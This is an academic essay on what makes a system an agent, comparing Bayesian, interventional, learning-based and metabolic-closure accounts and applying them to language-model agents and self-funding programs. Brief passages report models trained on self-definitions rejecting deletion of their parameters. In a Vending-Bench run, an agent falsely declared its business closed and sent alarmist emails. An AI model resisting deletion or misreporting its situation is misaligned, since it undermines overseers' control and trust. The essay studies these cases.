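Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison of stances into a calculation. An observer records what a system senses and does, and calculates how probable those actions would be under two hypotheses. One is that the system is a device, which follows a rule linking its current situation to an action. The other is that it is an agent, which pursues one of several possible goals and usually takes the best available step towards it. For each hypothesis, the observer averages the probability over the possible rules or goals.

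Orseau and colleagues treat the two hypotheses as equally probable at the start. Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability, then gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and a device could react only to its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation.

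| What the triangle did | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

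When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 made the agent hypothesis about 940 times as probable as the device hypothesis. The method also classified the roundabout route as an agent's, because reaching that balloon at all was hard to explain as a series of reactions. The result for random movement shows a limitation of the method. Neither hypothesis explains random movement well, so a high probability for one may only mean that the other explains it even worse.

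Whether an observer judges a system to be an agent also depends on the observer's computing resources. With unlimited computing time, an observer can describe a goal-seeking system as a device in a description not much longer than the one that treats it as an agent, because the device description can include a planner that works out the best steps. The evidence for agency then has an upper limit, however long the observer watches. If the observer penalizes the device hypothesis for computing time but does not penalize the agent hypothesis for planning, everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability of agency is subjective and reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

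### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, if their actions affected the world differently.

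Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, and its choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese:

choice → position → cheese

The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability:

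0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, the probability is 0.30. An experimenter can change p or q and let the mouse learn about the change through repeated trials.

| Ice (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
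| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

If the mouse's choices follow the last column, its policy depends on how its actions affect the world. Further interventions can reveal the mouse's goal. If the experimenter makes cheese equally likely on both sides, changes in the ice no longer affect the mouse's choice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that such a procedure recovers the correct graph of decisions and goals, assuming that agents choose optimally and that the experimenter can make them aware of every relevant change.

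A thermostat fails the test because, if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the alteration, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour according to rewards, in the same way. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the finished program generally does not. Excluders could welcome this conclusion, since they also trace an artefact's purposes to its makers.

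Language models complicate the verdict because they can respond to a description of a change. Suppose a fault in the shop program's pricing tool turns every discount into a surcharge, and someone tells the program. If it starts entering surcharges to produce discounts, it has passed a version of the heater test without retraining. A chat model could face a similar test if a user announced that he would do the opposite of whatever it advised. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because it is easy to describe a change to them. Someone might object that the model's rule for turning text into text never changed and that the announcement was only another input, but the same objection would apply to humans.

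### Learning what to do and why

The philosopher Fred Dretske argued that an agent's behaviour must happen because of what its internal states mean. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the theory with the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. It involves three conditions:

1. An internal state of the bird is correlated with red pellets being in view.
2. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
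3. It learns this partly because the state is correlated with red pellets.

The bird thus learns to use the state as a sign of red pellets, so the state represents them. The state's meaning then explains why the bird pecks, and a purely physical account of nerves and muscles would miss this explanation. Dretske's learning requirement excludes thermostats, because their manufacturers set up the connection between cold and heating. It also excludes a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should matter when evolution or design can produce the same connection.

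Butlin accepts the learning requirement for the sake of argument but thinks Dretske's theory is still too permissive. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some of its internal patterns came to produce the label "panda" because they were correlated with pictures of pandas. AlexNet meets all three conditions, yet it does not seem to pursue anything.

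On Butlin's account, AlexNet is not sensitive to instrumental value, the value an action has because of what it makes possible later. Its trainers gave it the correct answer for each picture, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next. A system trained by reinforcement learning receives only a reward, and its actions help determine what it faces next.

In an invented example, the shop program can charge a new customer a high price, which earns 3 and drives her away, or a low price, which earns 1 and brings her back to make a purchase that earns 4. Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning, keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. After an action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

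error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, Q(s, a) is the old estimate for the action just taken, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. The factor γ, here 0.9, reduces the weight of later rewards. At first the program's estimates are 1 for the low price and 3 for the high price. After the program has learned that a returning customer is worth 4, it tries the low price again. The error is then 1 + 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 3.6, so the estimate rises towards 4.6. The program comes to choose the low price because its estimate includes the later sale.

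Butlin concluded that basic language models are not agents. During training, such a model predicts the next word of an existing text, and its prediction does not affect its next input. A system that produces language would need two things to act for the sake of later results: training in which its outputs affected its later inputs, and a way to evaluate whole sequences of outputs. A language-model agent would meet both conditions if its developers rewarded it for completing long tasks in which an early search changed the text it received later.

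Butlin's account makes agency depend on a system's history. He counts a system as an agent even after its training stops, because what it learned still explains what it does. He denies agency to a second system that learned from examples of correct moves, even if it imitates the first perfectly. Orseau and colleagues' method would give the two systems the same score. Butlin also accepts that an exact replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. Soto and Sonnenschein's requirement of descent had a similar difficulty with the first cells.

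### Profiles and models of the world

Dung combines several of these ideas into a profile with five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness is the tendency to seek or maintain certain states in varied circumstances.
- Autonomy is the ability to start behaving without someone else's prompting and to learn instead of relying on built-in knowledge.
- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help.
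- Planning requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, and increases with how far ahead the system can plan.
- Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons.

On Dung's account, an agent must have some goal-directedness, but the other dimensions can vary independently. Dung says that ChatGPT lacks autonomy because it waits for a prompt, and that a language model without added tools lacks efficacy because it only produces text. A thermostat arguably has a little autonomy and efficacy, although a chat model may be far better at planning. Neither would then be more of an agent overall. The shop program gains autonomy from its loop and some efficacy from its tools, though it still relies on people to pack and deliver the goods.

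Dung assumes that artificial agency is conceptually possible, because an account that ruled it out could not describe differences among AI systems. This is a good reason for researchers to use the profile, but it is not evidence against the exclusion argument. Dung also finds it implausible that an AI system that behaved and functioned exactly like a human being would not be an agent. A defender of closure can agree, since a system with all of a human being's functions would also maintain itself.

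Other recent accounts focus on foresight. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) require an agent to build a model of its surroundings, use that model to compare the likely results of different actions, and reliably choose the best action. For example, someone deciding whether to walk or take the bus might value exercise at 5 and getting wet at −10. If the chance of rain is 0.8, walking has an expected value of 0.8 × (5 − 10) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, so she should take the bus if it has a higher expected value.

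A thermostat does not meet Adlam and colleagues' definition of an agent because it reacts without comparing anything. They also set aside definitions based on self-maintenance, because their subject is the deliberation that people recognise in themselves. They do not claim that theirs is the only correct concept of agency, so they offer an alternative to metabolic closure more than an argument against it. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) makes the bolder claim that agency is a real kind whose essential property is the ability to model the results of one's possible actions, and it extends this definition to artificial systems.

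The shop program would qualify under these accounts if it estimated what two prices would earn before choosing between them. Adlam and colleagues cite a proof that any system that can carry out long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect contain an accurate predictive model of those environments. If a language-model agent succeeds at such tasks, that is therefore evidence that it has a model of the world, though it would not show that the agent uses the model to compare its options.

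### Continuity and stable goals

A program could pass these tests on Monday and pursue an unrelated goal on Friday. Some authors therefore set conditions on how an agent behaves over time, which could exclude current systems without any appeal to metabolism.

In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) proposes that an AI agent must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep a representation of its environment between interactions. These requirements exclude basic chatbots. Bent then grades the systems that qualify on five dimensions, including coherence over time. The proposal is about what engineers should call an agent, and Bent avoids the word "agency" because of its philosophical meaning.

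Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil claim that an agent's actions must depend on its accessible history, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual, and must in turn change that history. They judged in 2024 that language models were not yet agents, but thought that an architecture with a memory and modules for using tools might produce one. Sekatskaya argues that reasoning models are already "emergent agents" if they value their own preservation and respond to reasons to a limited degree. She thinks future models would also need to have a stable personality and remain the same individual over time to become genuine digital agents.

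A chat model that starts every conversation afresh lacks continuity by design. The shop program has more continuity, because its saved notes influence what it orders next month. But saved notes do not show that its goals are stable. An experimenter could test this by giving it a long-term aim, such as keeping a cash reserve, and checking whether it still pursued the aim after thousands of steps, several restarts and some offers that conflicted with it. We cannot tell from Bent's definition or Sekatskaya's how current agents would perform, and the results might differ greatly between systems built on the same model.

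Orseau and colleagues' grid shows why an occasional change of goal need not count against agency. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The hypothesis that it was an agent with a single fixed goal scored 92.14, worse than the device hypothesis at 64.49 (lower scores are better). When they allowed the agent to change goals occasionally, the agent hypothesis improved to 30.30. Each extra change makes that hypothesis less probable, so a program that took up a new aim with every message might be easier to predict as a device reacting to the latest text.

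Conditions such as memory and steady goals seem better suited to distinguishing kinds of agent than to deciding what is an agent. A person with severe amnesia can still make tea on purpose, and a fickle person still acts each time she changes her mind. These conditions also exclude software only while it lacks memory and steady goals, and engineers can try to supply both without building a machine that repairs itself.

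### Thermostats and bacteria

Critics often object that these accounts count too many things as agents. If an agent is anything whose behaviour an observer can usefully predict from a goal, a thermostat qualifies. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that most people would not want to call a thermostat a true agent. A follower of Dennett can reply that a thermostat is an agent only in a very thin sense, because attributing a goal to it adds almost nothing to a description of its mechanism.

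The other reply is to raise the standard for agency. Kagan and colleagues propose that an agent's rules for transforming information must change as a result of its earlier activity. A thermostat fails this requirement because it processes its inputs in a fixed way, even if it has a memory. Requirements for learning, adaptation or foresight also exclude thermostats, but they have an awkward consequence for bacteria. The table compares the definitions. Several entries apply a definition to a case its authors do not discuss.

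| What makes a system an agent | Thermostat | Bacterium | Chat model | Shop program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires cause its behaviour | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Attributing a goal helps to predict it | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It learned to act on what its internal states represent | No | No, if it inherited its responses | Yes | Yes |
| It learned to act for the sake of later results | No | No, if it inherited its responses | Only with the right training | Only with the right training |
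| It would adapt if its actions had different effects | Only together with its designers | Only together with its evolution | If it adapts when told | If it adapts when told |
| It compares outcomes in a model of the world | No | No | Possibly | If it compares options before acting |

A bacterium that swims towards sugar by inherited reflex would keep doing so if an experimenter made the sugar poisonous. Natural selection might produce bacteria that avoided it, just as designers would produce a different thermostat. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that single-celled organisms regulate themselves but lack the autonomy that agency requires, because their reactions seem to depend on what kind of organism they are and not on what each individual has learned.

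So the disagreement with defenders of metabolic closure is about organisms as well as machines. Several of these definitions could count the shop program as an agent and exclude the bacterium, the case that led Kauffman to ask what acting on one's own behalf requires. A defender of closure can say that such definitions leave out what they were supposed to explain. Supporters of the definitions can answer that calling the bacterium an agent was only an ordinary way of speaking, and that Kauffman himself stipulated his definition.

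### Agency "as if"

Defenders of closure object that these accounts describe systems that only behave as if they were agents. Kagan and colleagues do not require metabolism, but they share part of this worry. They warn that anyone who infers agency from behaviour alone may mistake mimicry for agency, and that agency is not an objective feature of a system if it depends on an observer's frame of reference.

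This objection applies most clearly to Orseau and colleagues, who say that every physical system can be described as either an agent or a device. Their score measures how much sense it makes for a particular observer to use one description rather than the other, so a high score does not by itself establish genuine agency. The objection is weaker against Kenton and colleagues, because whether the shop program would compensate for a reversed pricing tool is a fact about the program, even if nobody ever reverses the tool.

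The modeller still chooses which variables to include. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning system with two parts, an actor that selects actions and a critic that predicts their rewards. A detailed graph contains two agents, while a coarser but equally accurate one contains a single agent. The experiments can reveal adaptation, but they do not determine which parts make up the individual that adapts, a question that closure of constraints is supposed to answer.

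Functionalists reject the contrast between real and "as if" agency. Sekatskaya would say that a state with the whole causal role of a desire is a desire, even if it occurs in silicon. But closure of constraints is also a causal organisation and does not require any particular material. A functionalist can therefore accept it as a requirement for agency, and needs a further reason to exclude self-maintenance from the functions that matter.

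Another objection is that a system's goals might be real but not its own. The shop program may adapt, plan and remember only to make the profits its owner wants. Dung replies that agency should not depend on where a system came from, since evolution, design and other processes could all produce goal-directedness. People did not choose their inherited drives or the upbringing that shaped their ambitions either. Those who would exclude artificial agents can answer that hunger, unlike the owner's wish for profit, helps keep the creature that feels it alive. Butlin instead traces a system's goals to its history of learning, which raises the question of whether training can give a system norms of its own.

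## Does reliance on outside power and hardware disqualify a system?

No organism makes the energy it runs on. Cows depend on grass, and grass depends on sunlight. If relying on outside supplies ruled out agency, there would be no agents. This parity objection is an obvious reply to anyone who excludes a program because it needs a power cable.

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) responds to the objection that a language model cannot be alive because it depends on machines and code it did not make. Hintze replies that no known organism builds itself entirely from scratch. Humans need a mate to reproduce and must eat certain amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that their bodies cannot make. A virus depends on its host even for metabolism.

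Montévil and Mossio's version of the closure criterion already allows a closed system to need energy, materials and some external constraints, so the objection works only against less careful versions. Defenders still have to say which kind of dependence disqualifies a system. They could require a system to obtain its energy through its own activity (a foraging condition), or to use its energy to rebuild the constraints that the energy flows through (a rebuilding condition). In describing the precariousness of life, Soto and Sonnenschein mention both that organisms have to search for food and that they synthesise their own chemical components. A bacterium in a pond does both, so organisms that receive a lot of help are a better test of which condition matters.

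### Organisms that receive help

A chick embryo lives on yolk that the hen packed into the egg, so it does not have to find food and fails the foraging condition, yet it turns the yolk into bone, muscle and feathers. A human embryo is a less clear case, because it builds much of the placenta through which its mother supplies it, and that could count as obtaining food. Few people would call an early embryo an agent, so its failure is not a serious problem for the foraging condition. Barandiaran and colleagues also note that their requirement of a self-defined identity applies to fully developed agents, and that an agent may depend heavily on others while it develops.

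A patient on a ventilator is a more serious problem for the foraging condition. Suppose a woman's breathing muscles are paralysed, so a machine pushes air into her lungs. A tube feeds her, and she writes letters with a device that tracks her eyes. She doesn't obtain her own food or oxygen, and the machine that keeps her alive runs on mains electricity, as a server does. She is plainly an agent, but the condition excludes her. A defender could loosen the condition to count asking or paying for care as obtaining it, but it would then no longer exclude a program that obtained its power by paying its own hosting bill.

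Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a nurse's care, like the mother's care for the kitten, meets a patient's needs without being the patient's action. By the same reasoning, the woman is the agent of her letters but not of her breathing. This explains why she counts as an agent despite her dependence, but it also means that obtaining energy is only one of the things an agent may or may not do.

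The comparison between the woman and the server fails on the rebuilding condition. The ventilator's electricity only moves air. Her cells use the oxygen to release energy from food, then use that energy to rebuild their own enzymes, membranes and muscle fibres. The hospital supplies materials, but nobody there assembles her proteins. Electricity entering the server moves charge through its transistors and leaves as heat, without building or repairing any of them.

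*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the view that minds are computations, describes how closely the two uses of energy are connected in a neuron. The cell's shared supply of ATP, a molecule that carries energy, powers the pumps that maintain the difference in ion concentrations across its membrane. Without that difference the neuron cannot fire, so its ability to signal at any moment depends on its metabolism.

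A pacemaker shows that an agent can rely on a part it did not build. The pacemaker's circuits count as a constraint because they turn battery current into timed pulses that trigger heartbeats, and each pulse leaves them unchanged. A surgeon replaces the device when its battery runs down. Boden holds that a pacemaker is not part of the body by the metabolic criterion, however closely it is tied to how the body works. In Montévil and Mossio's terms, it is an external constraint, and the patient's other constraints still form a closed set. Relying on one or more bought parts therefore need not disqualify a system. But the pacemaker supports a body that maintains itself, and a defender of closure will ask what part of a language-model agent corresponds to that body.

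Insect endosymbionts, bacteria that live permanently inside an insect's cells, are harder to classify. *Buchnera* lives in aphids and makes amino acids that are scarce in their diet of plant sap. It has lost most of its free-living ancestors' genes, including those for making membrane lipids. The aphid feeds it, so it fails the foraging condition. But it still builds ribosomes and enzymes that maintain one another, so it partly meets the rebuilding condition. Some other endosymbionts have lost genes for the protein-building machinery itself, and it is unclear whether they still have a closed set of their own or are now only parts of the insect.

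Guglielmo Militello argues, in a paper in the collection *‘Inter-Identities’ in Life, Mind, and Society* (2021), that a host cell creates a collective identity by controlling how its symbionts and organelles move. It is unclear whether symbiotic bacteria meet the rebuilding condition, but it is also unclear whether they act in their own right. Their history suggests that an organism can lose closure gradually, which is hard to reconcile with Varela's view that a system either makes itself or does not.

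Viruses fail both conditions. A virus particle outside a cell neither feeds nor repairs itself, and inside a cell the host's ribosomes build the new copies. Hintze counts viruses as clearly alive because they evolve, but a system can evolve without acting. Those who exclude artificial agents can accept that viruses evolve and still agree with Soto and Sonnenschein that viruses are not agents.

Sperm cells may be the hardest case for the rebuilding condition. A sperm cell swims and can steer by chemical signals, much as the bacterium does, but once mature it makes almost no new proteins. If rebuilding is necessary for agency, the sperm cell is probably not an agent. A defender of the condition can reply that the cell belongs to a larger reproductive process, or that it only looks like an agent. Both replies are consistent, but they make it harder to argue for closure on the grounds that we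 naturally describe a bacterium as going to get food.

| Case | Obtains its own energy | Rebuilds the parts that use it | Is it an agent on ordinary judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chick embryo | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| Ventilated patient who dictates letters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Patient with a pacemaker | Yes | Yes, except for the pacemaker | Yes |
| *Buchnera* in an aphid | No | In part | Unclear |
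| Virus | No | No | Doubtful |
| Sperm cell | In part, from the fluid around it | Hardly | It behaves like one |
| Grey Walter's tortoise | Yes | No | Disputed |

The foraging condition wrongly excludes the ventilated patient and admits the tortoise. The rebuilding condition is better, but meeting it cannot be enough for agency, since the embryo meets it without being an agent. The source of power is also irrelevant to the rebuilding condition. A server with its own solar panels would be no closer to meeting it than one on mains electricity, because neither rebuilds its processors.

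### What the artificial agent might be

To apply the rebuilding condition to a language-model agent, one must first specify which parts belong to it. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI character, mentions six framings of an AI self that other researchers distinguish: the weights (the numbers that training produced), a single running instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, and a model together with its tools and surroundings.

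In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue that this uncertainty weakens the claim that programs built on language models are agents. An agent has to be distinguishable from its surroundings and remain identifiable over time. But several agents can run on the same model, and an agent's apparent persistence depends on how someone selected or shortened the earlier text that the program feeds back to the model.

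The table applies the constraint analysis to five candidates. Its entries are constructed and describe ordinary commercial arrangements.

| Candidate | Main constraints | Who or what maintains them | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | The stored numbers | Storage systems and the staff who run them | Erasing every copy |
| A running process | Processors, loaded weights and a cache of earlier results | Memory circuits, technicians and the power supply | Stopping the run and discarding the cache |
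| The program with its memory | Script, notes, access to tools, and the model | The program writes its notes, and the operator maintains the rest | Deleting the script and notes, and perhaps replacing the model |
| A line of models | Training code, data, and the methods that pass from one version to the next | Engineers, with growing help from the models | Abandoning the line |
| The company with its models | Staff roles, contracts, data centres and models | Staff and suppliers, whom the company pays | Dissolving the company |

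In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which of these candidates, if any, might have a mind. They report that the philosopher David Chalmers treats a model as an abstract function defined by its weights and architecture. An abstract function cannot wear out and has nothing to repair, so closure can apply only to a stored or running copy. A stored copy of the weights acts as a constraint, because it shapes how input text becomes output text without changing itself, but it does nothing to preserve the disk that holds it.

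The running process is harder to locate than a disk. Beckmann and Butlin note that a company may process successive parts of one conversation in New York, Texas and California, while a single processor handles many conversations at once. They therefore see more promise in the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware. As the model reads each word or piece of a word, it stores results in a cache that later steps use. In their example, Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st word or piece draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions.

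The cache is the most plausible example of a constraint that a language model produces while it runs. It steers each later step, and each step leaves the earlier entries intact. Earlier entries help produce later ones, but later entries do nothing to preserve earlier ones. The memory circuits preserve them all. In the usual kind of memory chip, stored charge leaks away, so the circuits rewrite it many times a second. The cache is therefore precarious, since it disappears soon after the power fails, but running the model does not rebuild the circuits that preserve it. It is also unclear whether losing the cache ends anything, because the same model can recompute it from a saved transcript.

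A program with a lasting memory has more to maintain. The shop program writes notes that guide its later orders, and a more capable version might back them up and correct faults in its own script. If the operator keeps the notes but replaces the underlying model, the old individual is gone on the virtual-instance view. Chalmers prefers to identify the individual with a thread, a series of successive instances that carry on the same conversation, and on that view it could survive the change. We cannot use the closure criterion to choose between these views until someone finds a closed set, because that set is supposed to fix the individual's boundary.

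Hintze notes that language models already write code and data that developers use to train other models, and calls this a first step towards producing their own components. A line of models might therefore seem closer to a population of organisms, but helping to train a successor does not repair the model that helps. Hintze also had one of the smallest pre-trained models teach a new model from its own output. The new model copied the inherited instructions almost exactly but acquired only part of its parent's knowledge, and the process took billions of tokens and days of processor time. Each generation also needs processors that none of the models made.

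Asking a model what it is will not settle where its boundary lies. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained five models on different definitions of themselves. When trained to define themselves as their weights plus the tools, access and memory they act through, the models rejected deleting their parameters in 19–70% of responses. Four of the five did so less often than when they were trained to identify with their weights. The models' answers thus varied with the definition used in training, whereas a bacterium has the same membrane however anyone describes it.

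### Whose energy does a data centre use?

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, a defence of unplugging machines that seem sentient, argue that an AI system does not gain a metabolism if we draw its boundary around the whole data centre, which takes in energy and gives off heat. They attribute the energy use to the support system and not to the algorithm, which is a logical pattern that engineers impose on silicon. If the power fails, the hardware merely stops executing instructions, whereas an organism starts to decay as soon as its metabolism stops. Their conclusion concerns conscious subjects, but the argument would apply equally to agency if agency requires self-production.

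The distinction between a support system and the thing it supports is not enough on its own to disqualify a system, as Bekkers and Ciaunica's main example shows. They imagine a single plug that can power either a pleading AI or the incubator of a premature baby, and they would save the baby. But the incubator is also a support system, and its electricity is not the baby's metabolism. The relevant difference is that the baby uses warmth and food to build its own body.

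Organisms are also like computers in that their parts can work whether or not the whole survives. An enzyme can keep speeding up its reaction in a test tube after the cell it came from has died, just as a transistor can keep switching after a program ends. But unlike the cell, which made the enzyme, the program did not make the transistor.

The contrast between stopping and decaying has the same problem as Nave's contrast between the control centre and a cell, because dormant spores can also survive a pause. Boden accepts that a frozen spore might have no metabolism and still not be dead, as long as its metabolism could restart, whereas Maturana and Varela hold that any loss of self-production destroys the living system.

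Bekkers and Ciaunica also hold that there is no fact about where an AI ends and its processor, computing cluster and power grid begin. If they are right, there is also no fact that the energy use belongs to the support system rather than the AI. They would do better to argue that the AI fails the closure requirement wherever anyone draws the boundary. If the boundary encloses only the algorithm, the system has no energy supply and no body to repair. If it encloses the data centre, the system uses a great deal of energy, but it replaces its parts with ready-made ones and runs on controls that outsiders designed. Bekkers and Ciaunica say elsewhere in the paper that such a system does not produce itself. They would in principle accept a silicon system that did, and call it a new form of life.

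This stronger argument depends on the rebuilding condition and no longer depends on who owns the energy use. It also leaves open whether to draw the system's boundary more widely, because technicians do replace a data centre's failed processors, and the company pays them with revenue from its models.

### The commercial loop

A constructed argument for including the company starts from the way models earn their keep:

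1. A model serves its users well, so they pay for it.
2. The company spends part of the income on electricity, replacement processors and engineers.
3. The engineers and processors keep the model running, so it can go on serving users.
4. If the model serves users badly, its income falls and the company withdraws it.

The model's existence would then depend on its success. It might even pass Virenque and Mossio's test of whether an activity helps maintain the system that performs it, since the model's answers help pay for the processors it runs on.

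Domesticated crops persist through a similar loop. Maize scatters its seeds so poorly that it depends on people to plant them. Farmers sow seed from the plants that serve them best, so usefulness to farmers helps explain why maize exists. But a maize plant also builds its own roots and leaves from water, air and minerals. If it is an agent when it bends towards light, as Virenque and Mossio's account suggests, that is because of what it does to maintain itself, and farmers' choices do not affect that status.

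Like a crop, the model persists because people find it useful, but it does not grow as a crop does. It is more like a popular bread recipe. Bakers keep copying the recipe because people like the bread, and they drop recipes that sell badly, but nobody concludes from this that the recipe is an agent. Hintze gives the related example of bus schedules, which engineers often improve with algorithms that imitate natural selection. A schedule is still not alive, since it cannot replicate itself. Many things that are not agents survive because they are useful to others, so surviving this way does not establish agency.

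A recipe does nothing, whereas the model produces the answers that bring in the money. That difference may be decisive for anyone who defines agency by flexible behaviour, but it does not give the model closure, because the other steps needed for closure happen outside it. Managers decide which models to keep, purchasing staff order the processors, and technicians install them. The model contributes only one step, so the best candidate for closure is the company, just as closure in an organism belongs to the whole organism and not to the heart.

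Even the company is a doubtful case. It does not make its own processors, so its suppliers either provide external constraints or, because they depend on its orders, belong to a larger circle. Its staff rebuild their own bodies, and the company only pays their wages. Perrier and Bennett add that a corporation owes its stable identity to institutions such as the law. Jonas held that artefacts have an identity only because people accord them one, and the same may be true of a company. A company can still act through its staff, but its agency would then come from living people, so it would not show that the commercial loop can produce agency without them.

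The agent and the self-maintaining system might also have different boundaries. Mann (2024), in *How an Agential Account of Biological Individuality Can Come Apart*, argues that biologists need a concept of the individual as an agent, and that it can pick out different things from the concept of an organism. If so, showing that the company is the self-maintaining whole does not prove that the company, rather than the model, is the agent. But anyone who defends the model's agency this way has given up the claim that the commercial loop explains it, and needs another reason to call the model an agent. One possible reason is that a program with its own budget could take over some decisions that managers and purchasing staff now make.

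## Software that must earn the cost of its own running

A program can hold money in a wallet and pay its own hosting bill, and its creator can arrange for it to stop when the money runs out. Several groups built or simulated programs of this kind in 2025 and 2026. Some wanted to find out whether a language model could run a business. Others described the budget as a metabolism and an empty balance as death. The position paper *AGI Needs Hunger* argues that artificial systems need an "artificial hunger" of this sort to have real agency. Whether the comparison with hunger holds depends on what happens to the program when the money runs out and what the money pays for until then.

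### Automaton

On 17 February 2026, a developer known as Sigil announced Automaton, an open-source template for a language-model agent that has to pay for its own computing. The rule in Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's published description, is "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The program works as follows:

1. On its first run, it creates a cryptocurrency wallet and obtains a key to a computing service. Its creator gives it a name and a starting instruction.
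2. It then repeats a loop, in which a language model receives the instruction, the earlier conversation and the current balance, and chooses an action.
3. It pays for the model and the server out of its balance.
4. A separate process checks the balance on a schedule, even while the main loop sleeps.
5. As the balance falls, the program switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops inessential tasks. If the balance becomes critical, it uses the model as little as possible and seeks any source of revenue.
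6. At zero the program stops, and its official status is "dead".

In *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, an article for the cryptocurrency outlet Bankless, Christopher (2026) points out that agent wallets and scheduled wake-ups already existed. Conway Research combined them and required the program to earn enough to keep running. Christopher adds that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Research's computing service worked at any meaningful scale. Neither he nor Conway Research gives earnings for any automaton, so the project shows how to make a program's running depend on its balance, but not that such a program can cover its running costs.

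The stopping rule is a billing arrangement, though Conway Research writes of it, "This is not a punishment. It is physics." A supplier could extend credit to an automaton without changing the program, but nobody can waive a cell's need for energy. The saving measures also differ from starvation. A starving animal breaks down its own fat and muscle, and may be too weak to feed when food returns, whereas an automaton that runs short of money rents a cheaper model and can switch back as soon as it has the money.

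### Breaking even

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define the kind of system that Automaton is meant to become. A self-sovereign agent is a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts without continuing human participation. The economic part of the definition is a loop in which the agent earns money, holds it and spends it on its running costs. The agent funds itself if its expected revenue over some period, E[R], is at least as large as its costs over the same period:

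E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

The terms on the right are the costs of calling the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, making payments, and retrying failed work. Suppose the shop program expects to earn $20 a day and spends $9 on the model, $3 on tools, $2 on its server, $1 on payment fees and $3 on retries. Its costs total $18, so it funds itself with $2 to spare. If its failure rate doubles and retries cost $6, its costs rise to $21 and it loses money, even though its customers pay as much as before.

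A program that breaks even on average can still run out of money. In another invented case, a program gains $50 in a week with probability 0.6 and loses $50 with probability 0.4, for an average gain of $10 a week. If it starts with $50, its chance of ever running out is 0.4/0.6, or about 67%. If it starts with $200, it runs out only if losing weeks outnumber winning weeks by four, and the chance falls to (0.4/0.6)⁴, or about 20%. A sponsor's first deposit can therefore matter more to the program's survival than how well it trades. Qu and colleagues have their agent keep a reserve for this reason.

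Nor does breaking even show that a program has anything to lose, since its owner might have made up any shortfall.

Qu and colleagues became more cautious about the evidence as they revised their paper. In the March 2026 version, they cited tests in which agents could earn enough to cover their operating costs on a range of tasks. In the April version, they write that agents struggle to generate value consistently in long projects, and they cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test on freelance jobs in which even leading agents had success rates as low as 2.5%. That figure predates the models of mid-2026. They also complain that few tests measure revenue and operating cost together, although applying their condition requires knowing both.

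### Earnings in simulation

The best controlled evidence comes from simulated vending machines. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language-model agent ordered stock, set prices and paid fees over a long period. In the shortest run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the agent could not stock its machine. It searched for a support team that did not exist, then sent notices that the business had closed. Only the simulation's rules could close the business, so the fees continued, and the agent sent an emergency email about unauthorised charges.

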